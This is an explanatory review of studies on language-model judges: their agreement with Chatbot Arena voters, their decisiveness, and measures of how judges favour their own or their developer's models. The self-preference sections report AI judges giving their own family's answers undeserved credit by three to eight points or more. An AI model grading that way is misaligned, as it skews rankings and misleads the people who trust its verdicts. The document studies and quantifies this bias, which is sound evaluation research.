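A more capable judge does not reliably agree better with Arena voters. In a 2026 comparison of five recent judges, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked chatbots much as voters did. The larger and newer Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 matched the voters' order less well, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna barely matched it. Newer judges have improved far more at recognising correct answers than at predicting human preferences. A strong judge may therefore disagree with voters because it catches mistakes they miss, but its preferences may also differ from theirs for reasons unrelated to correctness.

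### Five recent judges on 4,000 Arena battles

The comparison comes from *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a preprint by Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim of CEO Business School. They preregistered the sample, hypotheses and analysis before requesting the verdicts that would test the hypotheses. They used a public set of Arena battles from April to July 2025, each with a prompt, two answers and one user's vote. After removing ties and longer conversations, they drew 4,000 battles among nine models: three from Anthropic, two each from Google and OpenAI, and one each from Alibaba and Mistral. The judges graded the same answers the voters had seen. In the Arena-Hard studies, judges and voters respond to different prompts, which can lower agreement even if their preferences are the same.

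Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders and justified its verdict in at most three sentences. An answer won if the judge picked it both times, and otherwise the battle counted as a tie. Han and Kim then fitted one Bradley-Terry ranking to each judge's results and another to the votes. For single verdicts they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

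A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Developer | Kappa | Kendall's tau | Reversed pairs out of 36 | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 | 13.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 | 17.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 | 22.1% |
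| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 | 14.9% |
| Majority of the five | – | 0.267 | 0.778 | 4 | – |

A random ranking would reverse 18 of the 36 pairs on average, so Luna's 15 is close to chance. Haiku and Flash-Lite, both low-cost models, reverse only two.

The kappas are low partly because every vote in the sample has a winner, so a judge's tie always counts as a disagreement. If votes split evenly between the left and right answers, Haiku's kappa of 0.266 means it matched the voter in about 69% of the battles where it picked a winner. The same estimate gives about 70% for Flash-Lite, 63% for Opus and 54% for Luna.

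Han and Kim had predicted that judges would often disagree with individual votes but still rank the models well, with a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8. The median kappa was 0.22, within the predicted range, but the median tau was only 0.667 (95% interval 0.556 to 0.722). Leaving out Luna raised it to 0.778, still below 0.8. Language made little difference, as Haiku's tau was 0.944 on English battles and 0.889 on the others.

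The evidence for Haiku's lead over Opus is stronger for single verdicts than for rankings. On 4,000 battles, the gap in kappa is more than three standard errors by a rough calculation, while the gap in tau comes from four pairs of models. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same tie and agreement rates as the real ones but with random errors, and every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. With nine models, the ranking alone cannot show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic.

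Luna's result may not represent what the model can do, because it ran with reasoning switched off, while Opus and Sonnet reasoned at low effort. But Haiku also ran without reasoning and Flash-Lite with very little, so running with little or no reasoning doesn't by itself make a judge disagree with voters. Han and Kim also planned to use a sixth judge, an open model, but dropped it for logistical reasons after seeing the results of the three Claude judges.

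### Why a judge can miss many votes and still rank models well

Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in a share w of battles, and a judge reverses each voter's choice at random with probability e. The judge's win share for A is then

0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (w − 0.5)

A stays ahead as long as e is below one half, but its lead shrinks. If A wins 60% of votes and the judge reverses one in five, A wins 56% of verdicts. About 65 votes would put A ahead 95% of the time, while it would take about 185 verdicts from the judge to do the same. If the judge also had a consistent bias of eight points against A, A would win only 48% of verdicts, and no number of prompts would reliably put it ahead.

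Han and Kim measured how many verdicts each judge needed to pick the voters' overall winner reliably. They took the 23 pairs of models in which the voters' favourite won at least 60% of the time, and drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 or 100 battles for each pair. They considered a sample size large enough if at least 95% of the samples gave the same winner as the voters overall.

| Source | Pairs settled with 25 | With 50 | With 100 | Not settled |
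|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The test favors the votes because it checks them against their own total, but Haiku and Flash-Lite still settled more pairs with 25 verdicts than the voters did with 25 votes. A judge that copied the voters but made random mistakes could not do this, because it would always need more verdicts than votes to settle the same number of pairs.

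A better explanation is that voters differ from one another, while the judge consistently follows typical preferences. Suppose 70% of readers prefer A's answer on four prompts in five, and 70% prefer B's on the fifth. A then wins 62% of votes. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite gives A 80% of verdicts, so a few prompts are usually enough to show that A is ahead. This judge still agrees with a single voter only 70% of the time, about the same rate as Haiku and Flash-Lite. Low agreement with individual votes can therefore reflect disagreement among people rather than a poor judge.

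Another result from the study fits this explanation. In the 2,351 battles where Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. Independent disagreements would have produced a figure of 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have chosen an answer that most readers would reject. Han and Kim cannot separate these causes with one vote per battle, but they note that when they combined many battles for each of 23 pairs, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion.

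### Decisive judges and biased judges

A larger study, *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), tested whether rankings go wrong because of errors tied to particular models. It examined 48 judge configurations. Ten language models each judged in four formats: a score from 0 to 100, a verbal rating from "very bad" to "very good", the probability of answering "yes" when asked if the answer is good, and a comparison with a baseline. The other eight judges were reward models, which are trained on preferences and give each answer a single numerical score. Each judge graded 63 models' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. *JuStRank* compared the resulting rankings with the Arena's August 2024 ranking for hard English prompts, which included 59 of the models.

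Gera and colleagues described a judge's decisiveness by plotting its win rate for each pair of models against the voters' win rate and fitting a curve. The curve is the cumulative beta distribution with both parameters equal to α. When α is 1, the judge's win rates match the voters'. A larger α moves them towards 0% and 100%. At α = 4, for example, a 60% win rate among voters becomes 71% with the judge, and an 80% win rate becomes 97%. An α below 1 moves win rates towards 50%.

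Stretching never reverses a pair, so the team removed it before measuring bias. A judge's bias towards a model s is

B(s) = average over opponents t of [judge's win rate of s over t − F(voters' win rate of s over t)]

where F is the fitted curve. The standard deviation of B across all models, δ, shows how unevenly the judge treats them. The table gives both measures for some of the configurations, with rankings from a Bradley-Terry fit.

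| Judge and format | Kendall's tau | Decisiveness α | Bias δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, reward model | 0.819 | 1.84 | 0.085 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, verbal rating | 0.817 | 4.76 | 0.079 |
| GPT-4o, comparison with baseline | 0.809 | 3.07 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, score | 0.805 | 4.33 | 0.087 |
| GPT-4o mini, score | 0.804 | 2.91 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4o, score | 0.774 | 2.15 | 0.077 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probability of "yes" | 0.741 | 0.60 | 0.061 |
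| Llama 3.1 405B, comparison with baseline | 0.730 | 3.58 | 0.112 |
| GPT-4o mini, comparison with baseline | 0.659 | 1.41 | 0.111 |
| Mistral Large, probability of "yes" | 0.369 | 1.17 | 0.123 |

Across the 48 configurations, tau correlated with decisiveness at 0.55 and with bias at −0.56. The two traits were almost unrelated (−0.07), so together they account for a little under 60% of the variation in tau. The link with bias partly results from the method, because Gera and colleagues measured both bias and tau against Arena votes. Decisiveness may matter because random errors pull win rates towards 50%, so a very indecisive judge is often a noisy one.

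A judge can get the size of every lead wrong and still rank models well. The squared error of a judge's win rates had a correlation of only −0.19 with tau, while the share of model pairs in which it picked the voters' winner had a correlation of 0.96. Accuracy on single answers was a weaker guide to how well a judge ranked models. Gera and colleagues compared their results with RewardBench, which tests how often judges pick the better of two answers, and found that the judges that scored best on it were not always the best at ranking models. Gao and colleagues had found a similar mismatch.

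Most judges shared some biases. They often ranked Athene-70B first, well above where voters placed it, and their median rank for GPT-4-0613 was 38th, compared with 27th in the Arena. Some judges also overrated themselves, but not consistently. For example, Llama 3 70B did so when it gave scores, but Llama 3.1 70B did not.

The study gives only limited evidence that stronger models make better judges. When scoring answers, Llama 3.1 70B had a tau of 0.798, compared with 0.749 for the older Llama 3 70B, but the larger Llama 3.1 405B was hardly better at 0.805. GPT-4o was far better than GPT-4o mini at comparing answers with a baseline but slightly worse at scoring them. The effect of format can also differ between studies. Gao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B did worse when it scored answers separately, while Gera and colleagues found that it did better.

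These taus can't be compared directly with those for the nine 2025 models, because a large and varied set of models contains many easy pairs. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) gives the same warning about judges for search systems.

### Which models do the recent judges rate differently from voters?

The rankings in the 2026 study were compatible with random errors, but Han and Kim found systematic differences when they grouped the models by developer. They scored each win as 1, each tie as 0.5 and each loss as 0, then subtracted the voters' average from the judge's. A difference of +0.10 is equivalent to ten extra wins in 100 battles.

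| Judge | Anthropic models | Google models | OpenAI models | Mistral model | Alibaba model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.101 | +0.081 | −0.019 | −0.159 | −0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.072 | +0.091 | +0.002 | −0.154 | −0.169 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.104 | +0.126 | +0.099 | −0.066 | −0.032 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.245 | −0.114 | −0.074 | −0.125 | −0.145 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.110 | +0.155 | +0.125 | −0.105 | −0.062 |

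Decisiveness could explain much of why Flash-Lite seems to favour Google's models and Haiku seems to penalise its own developer's. Voters put the Google and OpenAI models in the first four places and the three Claude models in the last three. A judge that exaggerated the voters' preferences would raise the first group and lower the second, as Haiku and Flash-Lite do. Han and Kim did not correct for this, so Flash-Lite's preference for Google models is weak evidence of favouritism.

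Opus, Sonnet and Luna instead raise the models that voters placed last. Random errors could do the same by pulling every win rate towards 50%. But Opus and Sonnet also raise Google's models, which random errors would not do because those models were already near the top. Luna's errors don't look random either. Its win rates differed significantly from 50% on 14 of the 23 pairs that voters had clearly separated, whereas coin flips would have produced about one significant result. On seven of those 14 pairs, Luna favoured the model that voters had ranked lower.

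A judge's bias towards a few models can greatly change a ranking of nine. Moving the three Claude models from the bottom to the top would reverse 18 pairs, even if the other six stayed in the same order. The Opus judge ranks Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters rank it seventh. This difference accounts for at least three of the judge's six reversed pairs.

### Checking one judge against another

If nobody has collected votes, a developer may repeat a comparison with a judge from another company and trust the result if the two judges agree. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs that voters had clearly separated. Precision is the share of a judge's significant conclusions that match the voters'. Coverage is the share of the 23 pairs for which the judge, or both judges together, reached a conclusion.

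| Source of the conclusion | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Flash-Lite alone | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Luna alone | 7 of 14 | 61% |
| Sonnet alone | 17 of 19 | 83% |
| Opus alone | 15 of 17 | 74% |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 22 of 23 | 100% |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 35% |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 35% |

Requiring two judges to agree raised average precision from 0.80 to 0.90, which supported the preregistered hypothesis. But all of the gain came from filtering out Luna's wrong conclusions. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite did not raise precision because both made the same mistake on the same pair. Combining Luna with either of them left 15 of the 23 comparisons without a conclusion, and the remaining conclusions were slightly less accurate than those of the better judge alone.

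A developer without votes would not know which of these situations applied. If Haiku and Luna disagreed on most pairs, the developer would see that at least one was unreliable, but not which. The developer could use a small set of human votes to find out.

### Does judge quality carry over between test sets?

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 with objectively correct labels, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. None of these tests measures agreement with the Arena's ranking, but comparing results on MT-Bench and JudgeBench shows whether a judge that recognises correct answers also predicts what people prefer.

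| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench (rank) | Kappa on JudgeBench (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 (9) | 0.487 (14) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.447 (10) | 0.603 (10) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 (15) | 0.653 (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.484 (4) | 0.782 (3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) |
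| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa on correctness nearly doubled, while kappa on human preferences hardly changed. Gemini improved on both, but much more on correctness. Llama 3.3 70B predicts preferences better than most of the 21 judges but is almost the worst at picking correct answers. It ranks 15 places lower on correctness than on preferences, the largest drop in the study, although the abstract gives the maximum as 14.

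The Spearman correlation between the judges' published ranks on MT-Bench and JudgeBench is only 0.50, compared with 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench. Part of the mismatch is noise, because the 21 judges' kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.376 and 0.511, and judges with adjacent ranks differ by 0.006 on average, which is less than the sampling error. Still, a judge's accuracy at identifying correct answers gives only a rough idea of how well it predicts preferences.

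The larger Claude models agree with people better than Haiku 4.5 does on MT-Bench, the opposite of the result on Arena battles. The two studies used different versions of Opus and Sonnet and different human raters, with MT-Bench relying mostly on graduate students comparing chatbots from early 2023. Together, the results don't show that smaller judges are generally closer to human preferences. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could, so neither study shows how the newest judges perform with full reasoning.

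The MT-Bench kappas seem low given the familiar claim that judges agree with people about 85% of the time. Chance agreement, which is Norman and colleagues' explanation, accounts for only part of the gap. If judges and people would agree by chance a third of the time, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, not 0.48. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, because their percentages leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while their kappas apparently include them.

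Repeatable verdicts don't make a judge accurate either. Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts in the study, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but also the strongest preference for answers in a particular position.

### Better judgment or different taste?

Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, though they say their data don't test this. The JudgeBench results make it plausible, since recent Claude models are very good at finding the correct answer when there is one. The Arena's own data also lend some support, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose in the ranking when Arena researchers adjusted votes for length and formatting in 2024. Opus and Sonnet may similarly rank Claude models higher than voters did in the 2025 battles because they discount presentation that voters rewarded.

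But a judge that can find a correct answer may not rely on this ability when it grades ordinary conversations. Many Arena prompts, such as a request for a poem, have no correct answer. Opus and Sonnet may simply favour answers with a tone or structure like their own. Luna, an OpenAI model, favours Claude models even more strongly, so a preference for one's own developer can't fully explain the pattern, but the judges could still share a preference for certain kinds of answers.

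To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need correctness labels for the battles where judge and voter disagree. Suppose experts check 300 such battles where exactly one answer is correct. If Opus picked the correct answer in 240 of them, better judgment would explain most of its disagreement with voters on that kind of prompt. If it picked the correct answer in 150, it would be no more accurate than the voters it disagreed with. Han and Kim have released their verdicts and the battle identifiers, so another team could add the labels.

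Battles between two equally correct answers would test a judge's taste more directly. If a judge disagrees with voters only because it rewards correctness, it should show no extra preference for Claude models in these battles. Researchers could also compare Opus's ranking with the style-controlled Arena ranking. If the disagreement arises because voters like length and formatting, Opus's ranking should match the style-controlled ranking better than the ordinary one.

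*A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (Frick, Li and colleagues) combines 16,038 Arena preference pairs with 81,760 answers that have verifiable correctness labels. The preferences and labels belong to different sets of answers, so the data can show whether a judge is better at matching voters or at identifying correct answers, but not whether the judge or the voters were right in a particular disagreement. Arena has also launched a leaderboard that accounts for both factual accuracy and human preference. If the larger Claude judges agreed better with that leaderboard than with the ordinary one, that would suggest they reward accuracy more than voters do.

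### A judge trained on Arena votes

Developers can also train a judge to predict votes rather than rely on a general-purpose model. On 30 July 2026, Arena, the site's operator, introduced AutoEval, which gives new models a provisional score before enough people have voted on them. AutoEval has the new model answer real prompts from the site, then uses scores from a reward model trained on millions of votes to estimate the probability that a voter would prefer the new answer to an existing one. It combines these estimates with human votes on other models to produce an Arena score.

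Arena claims that its text reward model predicts human preferences 8 to 10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 judges. Arena doesn't say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. If a general-purpose judge matched 60% of votes, the reward model would match 66% with a 10% relative gain and 70% with a 10-point gain.

The operator also tested AutoEval on models released after its training data ended in April 2026, and reports a ranking correlation above 0.98 with scores from live votes. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models in over 90% of cases when their Arena scores differed by more than ten points, and in every case when they differed by more than 15. If independent researchers confirmed these results, AutoEval would be far better at comparing closely ranked models than the general-purpose judges in Gao and colleagues' study, whose agreement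 fell sharply when models were around 40 points apart.

A reward model trained on Arena votes learns to agree with Arena voters. The test on later models is evidence that it can predict new votes, but if voters prefer a confident mistake, a reward model that predicts their votes well will score it highly too. Voters' tastes also change, and Arena says the model has to keep learning from recent votes to follow those changes.

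## How much do judges favour their own developer's models, and does it spoil the ranking?

Judges often give their own developer's models more credit than other judges or human voters do. In a 2026 comparison of four open model families, the extra credit was three to eight percentage points. That hardly affects a correlation across models of very different strength, but it can decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher. Earlier studies probably overstated the problem, because they counted some deserved wins and ordinary mistakes as favouritism.

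### A judge may rate its own models highly because they are better

Self-preference means that a judge favours its own answers more than a fair reference would. Family preference is the same bias towards other models from the judge's developer or model series. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, use human annotators as the reference, so a judge shows self-preference if it scores its own answers higher than other answers that the annotators consider equally good.

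Measuring a judge's bias requires a reference to compare its scores with. Suppose a GPT judge gives GPT models a 60% win rate and Claude models 45%. The 15-point gap could be entirely favouritism, or the GPT models could be that much better. If they are actually 20 points better, the judge is biased against them.

Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google's guidance on auditing judges warns that they can give related models higher scores. Measuring this bias requires a second opinion on the same answers, and studies get it from different sources.

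### Comparing a judge with human voters

Human votes are the natural reference for a benchmark meant to predict the Arena's ranking. If a model wins 50% of a set of battles according to voters and 55% according to the judge, the judge's lift for that model is five percentage points.

Zheng and colleagues compared judge models' preferences with people's in the 2023 MT-Bench study, an early test for self-preference. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models. They concluded that they had too little data to say whether self-preference was real.

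Li and colleagues looked at ranks instead. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, GPT models moved up 0.6 places on average and Claude models moved down 0.8, across nine models. These shifts are consistent with family preference but small compared with this judge's typical error of about two places. Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts are also more technical than the Arena's, so GPT models may have gained because they were better at technical work. If each of the nine models moved by its family's average and nothing else changed, the Spearman correlation with the Arena across the benchmark's 20 models would fall by less than 0.005.

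A more recent result suggests a much larger bias. In *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published on 30 September 2026, Arena reports that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. This increase is relative, so its effect on a ranking depends on how often voters choose the model's answers. If voters chose them in 40% of battles, a judge with this bias would choose them in 68%, a difference of 28 points. If voters chose them in 10%, the judge would choose them in 17%, a difference of seven points. The figure concerns a judge's own answers, so it doesn't show how the judge treats other models from the same developer.

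Measuring a lift against votes takes a lot of them. For each battle, subtract the voter's choice from the judge's, so that the result is +1 if only the judge picked the judge's own model, −1 if only the voter did, and 0 if they agreed. If they disagree on 30% of battles, the number of battles needed to detect a five-point lift 80% of the time is about

n = (2.8 / 0.05)² × 0.3 ≈ 940

All 940 battles must include an answer from the judge's own model. The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance threshold with the 80% chance of detection. A test with 100 such battles would usually miss a lift of this size.

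Even with enough votes, a lift may be deserved, because the judge may have noticed mistakes that voters missed.

### Gold judgments and answers with a known solution

Because votes are expensive, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use gold judgments as a stand-in for the true quality of answers. Their measure, the DBG score, is

DBG score = judge's score for its own answers − gold score for the same answers

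Suppose a judge picks its own answers over a rival's in 70% of comparisons, and those answers win 62% under the gold judgments. The judge's model leads its rival by 40 points in the judge's verdicts (70% to 30%), but the DBG score is only 8 points (70 minus 62).

The gold judgments come from other language models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a version in which they were the majority vote of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of the three belongs to a family under test, but all three may favour certain formatting or phrasing that people don't. A judge with a DBG score of zero agrees with these three models but may still disagree with Arena voters.

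Numerical scores raise another difficulty, because judges and people may use the scale differently. If a judge rates other models' answers two points higher than people do, and its own two and a half points higher, only the extra half point is self-preference. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier studies for assuming that judges and people rate in the same way. Their statistical method adjusts for answer quality, and they still find family preference.

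In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that studies of subjective tasks can't show whether self-preference is harmful or reflects better answers from stronger models. They therefore tested judges on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, where a program or an answer key can check the answers. Some of the self-preference they found was justified, because the judge's own answer was better.

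*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares answers of equal quality, so any consistent preference for the judge's own must be bias. Across 20 models, more capable models didn't reliably show less self-preference. Self-preference also depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on revising text to meet checkable instructions and found little or no self-preference.

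### Mistakes on hard questions can look like favouritism

An answer key shows when a judge picks its own wrong answer, but not why. A model that fails a question will often struggle to judge answers to it, so it might pick a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues tested this explanation.

They first split a judge's net bias into two parts:

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − r)

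Here a is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, u is how often the judge picks its own answer when it is worse, and r is how often it picks its own answer when it is better. If a is 60%, u is 40% and r is 90%, the judge gives itself undeserved wins in 16% of comparisons and denies itself deserved wins in 6%, for a net bias of 10 percentage points. Roytburg and colleagues focus on u, because undeserved wins are the ones that favouritism could produce.

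They then replaced the judge's own worse answer with another model's worse answer to the same question, and kept the competing answer the same. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, authorship can't explain the original mistake. Self-preference is the difference between how often the judge picks its own worse answer and how often it picks the replacement.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judges' general difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured. About half the results lost statistical significance, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative one.

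The table shows results for AlpacaEval prompts, where gold judgments decided which answer was worse.

| Judge | Picks its own worse answer | Extra compared with other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
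| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

The smallest Qwen judge picks its own answer in half the cases where that answer is worse. It is probably guessing rather than favouring itself, because it picks other models' worse answers equally often. Larger Qwen judges make fewer of these mistakes, but authorship explains more of the mistakes that remain. The corrected measure therefore suggests that self-preference rises with size, although the original measure would show it falling.

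The correction is also imperfect, because two answers can both lose to the same competitor, one narrowly and the other badly. If a strong judge's own answers tend to lose narrowly, the judge has some reason to pick them more often than the replacements. Some of the 11.9 points for Qwen 2.5 32B could therefore still reflect the quality of its answers.

A judge's general mistakes usually harm a ranking less than favouritism does, because they can benefit wrong answers from any developer's models. But a judge may fail on the same questions as other models from its own developer. It would then miss their mistakes more often than those of rival models, and they would rise in the ranking even if the judge didn't prefer their writing.

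### Holding the evaluated family fixed and changing the judge

Judges also favour their own family when judges from different families grade the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The prompts were 194 from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, another set of realistic user requests. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers.

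If a judge picked the same answer in both orders, that answer received all the support for the comparison. If the judge changed its pick, each answer received half. Let P(j, c) be the average support that judge family j gives to evaluated family c. A common way to measure the bias of family f is to compare how its judge treats different families:

raw gap = P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other evaluated families

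This mixes bias with quality, because a strong family earns more support from every judge. Awuni and colleagues instead compare how different judges treat the same family:

corrected lift = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judges

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from other judges | Raw gap | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 points | 7.6 points |
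| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.7 points | 3.4 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.8 points | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | 7.6 points |

Across the four families, the raw gap had a correlation of 0.95 with ability, so Qwen, the strongest family, looks very biased on the raw measure, and Yi, the weakest, looks fair. After the correction, Qwen and Yi have the same lift. The average lift is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

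A noisy judge could produce some of this pattern without any family preference, since random mistakes pull support towards 50%. This may partly explain Yi's lift, because the other judges gave Yi 42.1% and its own judge gave it almost exactly 50%. Noise can't explain the other three lifts, because the Qwen and Llama judges moved their families further above 50%, and the Gemma judge moved Gemma from below 50% to above it.

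Awuni and colleagues also checked whether people saw a difference in quality that the other judges had missed. Two researchers labelled 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them, and agreed on 266. The team could match 248 of these to verdicts from all four judges. In a regression on those pairs, the coefficient for a judge and a model sharing a family was 0.370 before the team added the human verdict and 0.382 afterwards, so the human verdicts didn't explain the judges' preference for their own family. The check is weak, since it relied on two people who agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, but it gives no sign that the favoured answers were better.

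The corrected lift measures how much a family's result depends on the judge, not which judge is closer to Arena voters. If the other three judges underrated Gemma's models, those models would show a lift under Gemma's judge even if that judge agreed perfectly with the voters.

#### Familiar text may explain much of the lift

Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from text by other models and people with some accuracy. Among the models they fine-tuned, those that were better at recognising their own text showed stronger self-preference. But the judges in Awuni and colleagues' study never saw their own answers, so family preference doesn't require a judge to recognise its own text.

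Familiarity is a simpler explanation. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and the average log-probability measures how predictable the text is to that model. In Awuni and colleagues' study, this average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, so each token in the same-family answers was about twice as probable on average. When the team accounted for predictability, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

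This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because the features that make an answer predictable to a model may also lead it to rate the answer highly. To test whether familiarity is the cause, an experiment would have to vary how predictable answers are without changing their quality.

#### The direction of the bias is clearer than its size

Many of the judges were unstable. Swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict on 55.4% of comparisons overall and 78.8% for Gemma. A judge with a stable preference that made independent random mistakes would change its verdict at most half the time, so the order of the answers must have influenced some of Gemma's verdicts.

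When a judge's verdict changes after the answers swap positions, splitting its support equally stops position from favouring either family, but also hides any family preference on those comparisons. Where the verdict stayed the same, the average lift was 21.1 points. That probably overstates the typical bias, because it excludes cases where a judge had no firm preference, and Qwen's judge contributes more of the remaining comparisons than Gemma's.

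Across 72 ways of running the analysis, the lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Without Qwen as a judge, it was 3.7 points. The study used small and medium-sized open models from 2024 and no closed judges, so its estimates may not apply to current GPT, Claude or Gemini judges.

### When a five-point lift changes the ranking

The effect of a lift on the ranking depends on how far apart the models are. Suppose six models alternate in the voters' ranking between a rival developer (R) and the judge's own developer (J). An R model is first, and each model's win rate is three points below that of the model above it. The judge adds five points to each J model.

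| Model | Win rate with voters | Rank with voters | Win rate with the judge | Rank with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 60% | 1 | 60% | 2 |
| J1 | 57% | 2 | 62% | 1 |
| R2 | 54% | 3 | 54% | 4 |
| J2 | 51% | 4 | 56% | 3 |
| R3 | 48% | 5 | 48% | 6 |
| J3 | 45% | 6 | 50% | 5 |

The judge reverses three of the 15 pairs: R1 and J1, R2 and J2, and R3 and J3. Kendall's tau is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Every model moves by one place, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 36/210 = 0.83.

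The same lift would move a J model above any rival that leads it by less than the lift. If neighbouring models were ten points apart, no pairs would be reversed, and tau and Spearman would both be 1. If they were 1.5 points apart, five pairs would be reversed, and tau would fall to 0.33 and Spearman to 0.49.

If we add 14 models whose scores are too far from those of these six, and from one another, for a five-point lift to change their order, the judge still reverses the same three pairs, but now out of 190. Tau rises to 0.97 and Spearman to 0.995, even though a model from the judge's own developer has replaced a rival's in first place. The overall correlation can therefore be high even when bias decides the order of closely matched models.

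Confidence agreement can also fail to reveal the bias, and can even rise because of it. Suppose the Arena separates all 15 pairs in the six-model example, and the benchmark's confidence intervals extend 1.8 points either side of each score. Without the lift, the benchmark orders ten pairs correctly but can't separate the five pairs of neighbours, which are three points apart, so its confidence agreement is 10/15, or 0.67. With the lift, three of those neighbouring pairs are reversed, but they are only two points apart, so the benchmark can't separate them and they score 0 instead of −1. In the other two, a J model was already ahead, and the lift widens the gap enough for the benchmark to separate them correctly. The remaining ten pairs stay separated in the right order, so confidence agreement rises to 12/15, or 0.80, even though the ranking is worse.

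Using a baseline from the judge's own family doesn't remove the problem. In the original Arena-Hard-Auto, both the judge and the baseline were GPT-4 models. Suppose the judge adds five points to the GPT side of any comparison with another developer's model. A GPT model gains nothing against the GPT baseline, because both belong to the same family, but a Claude model loses five points, so the GPT model still gains five points relative to the Claude model.

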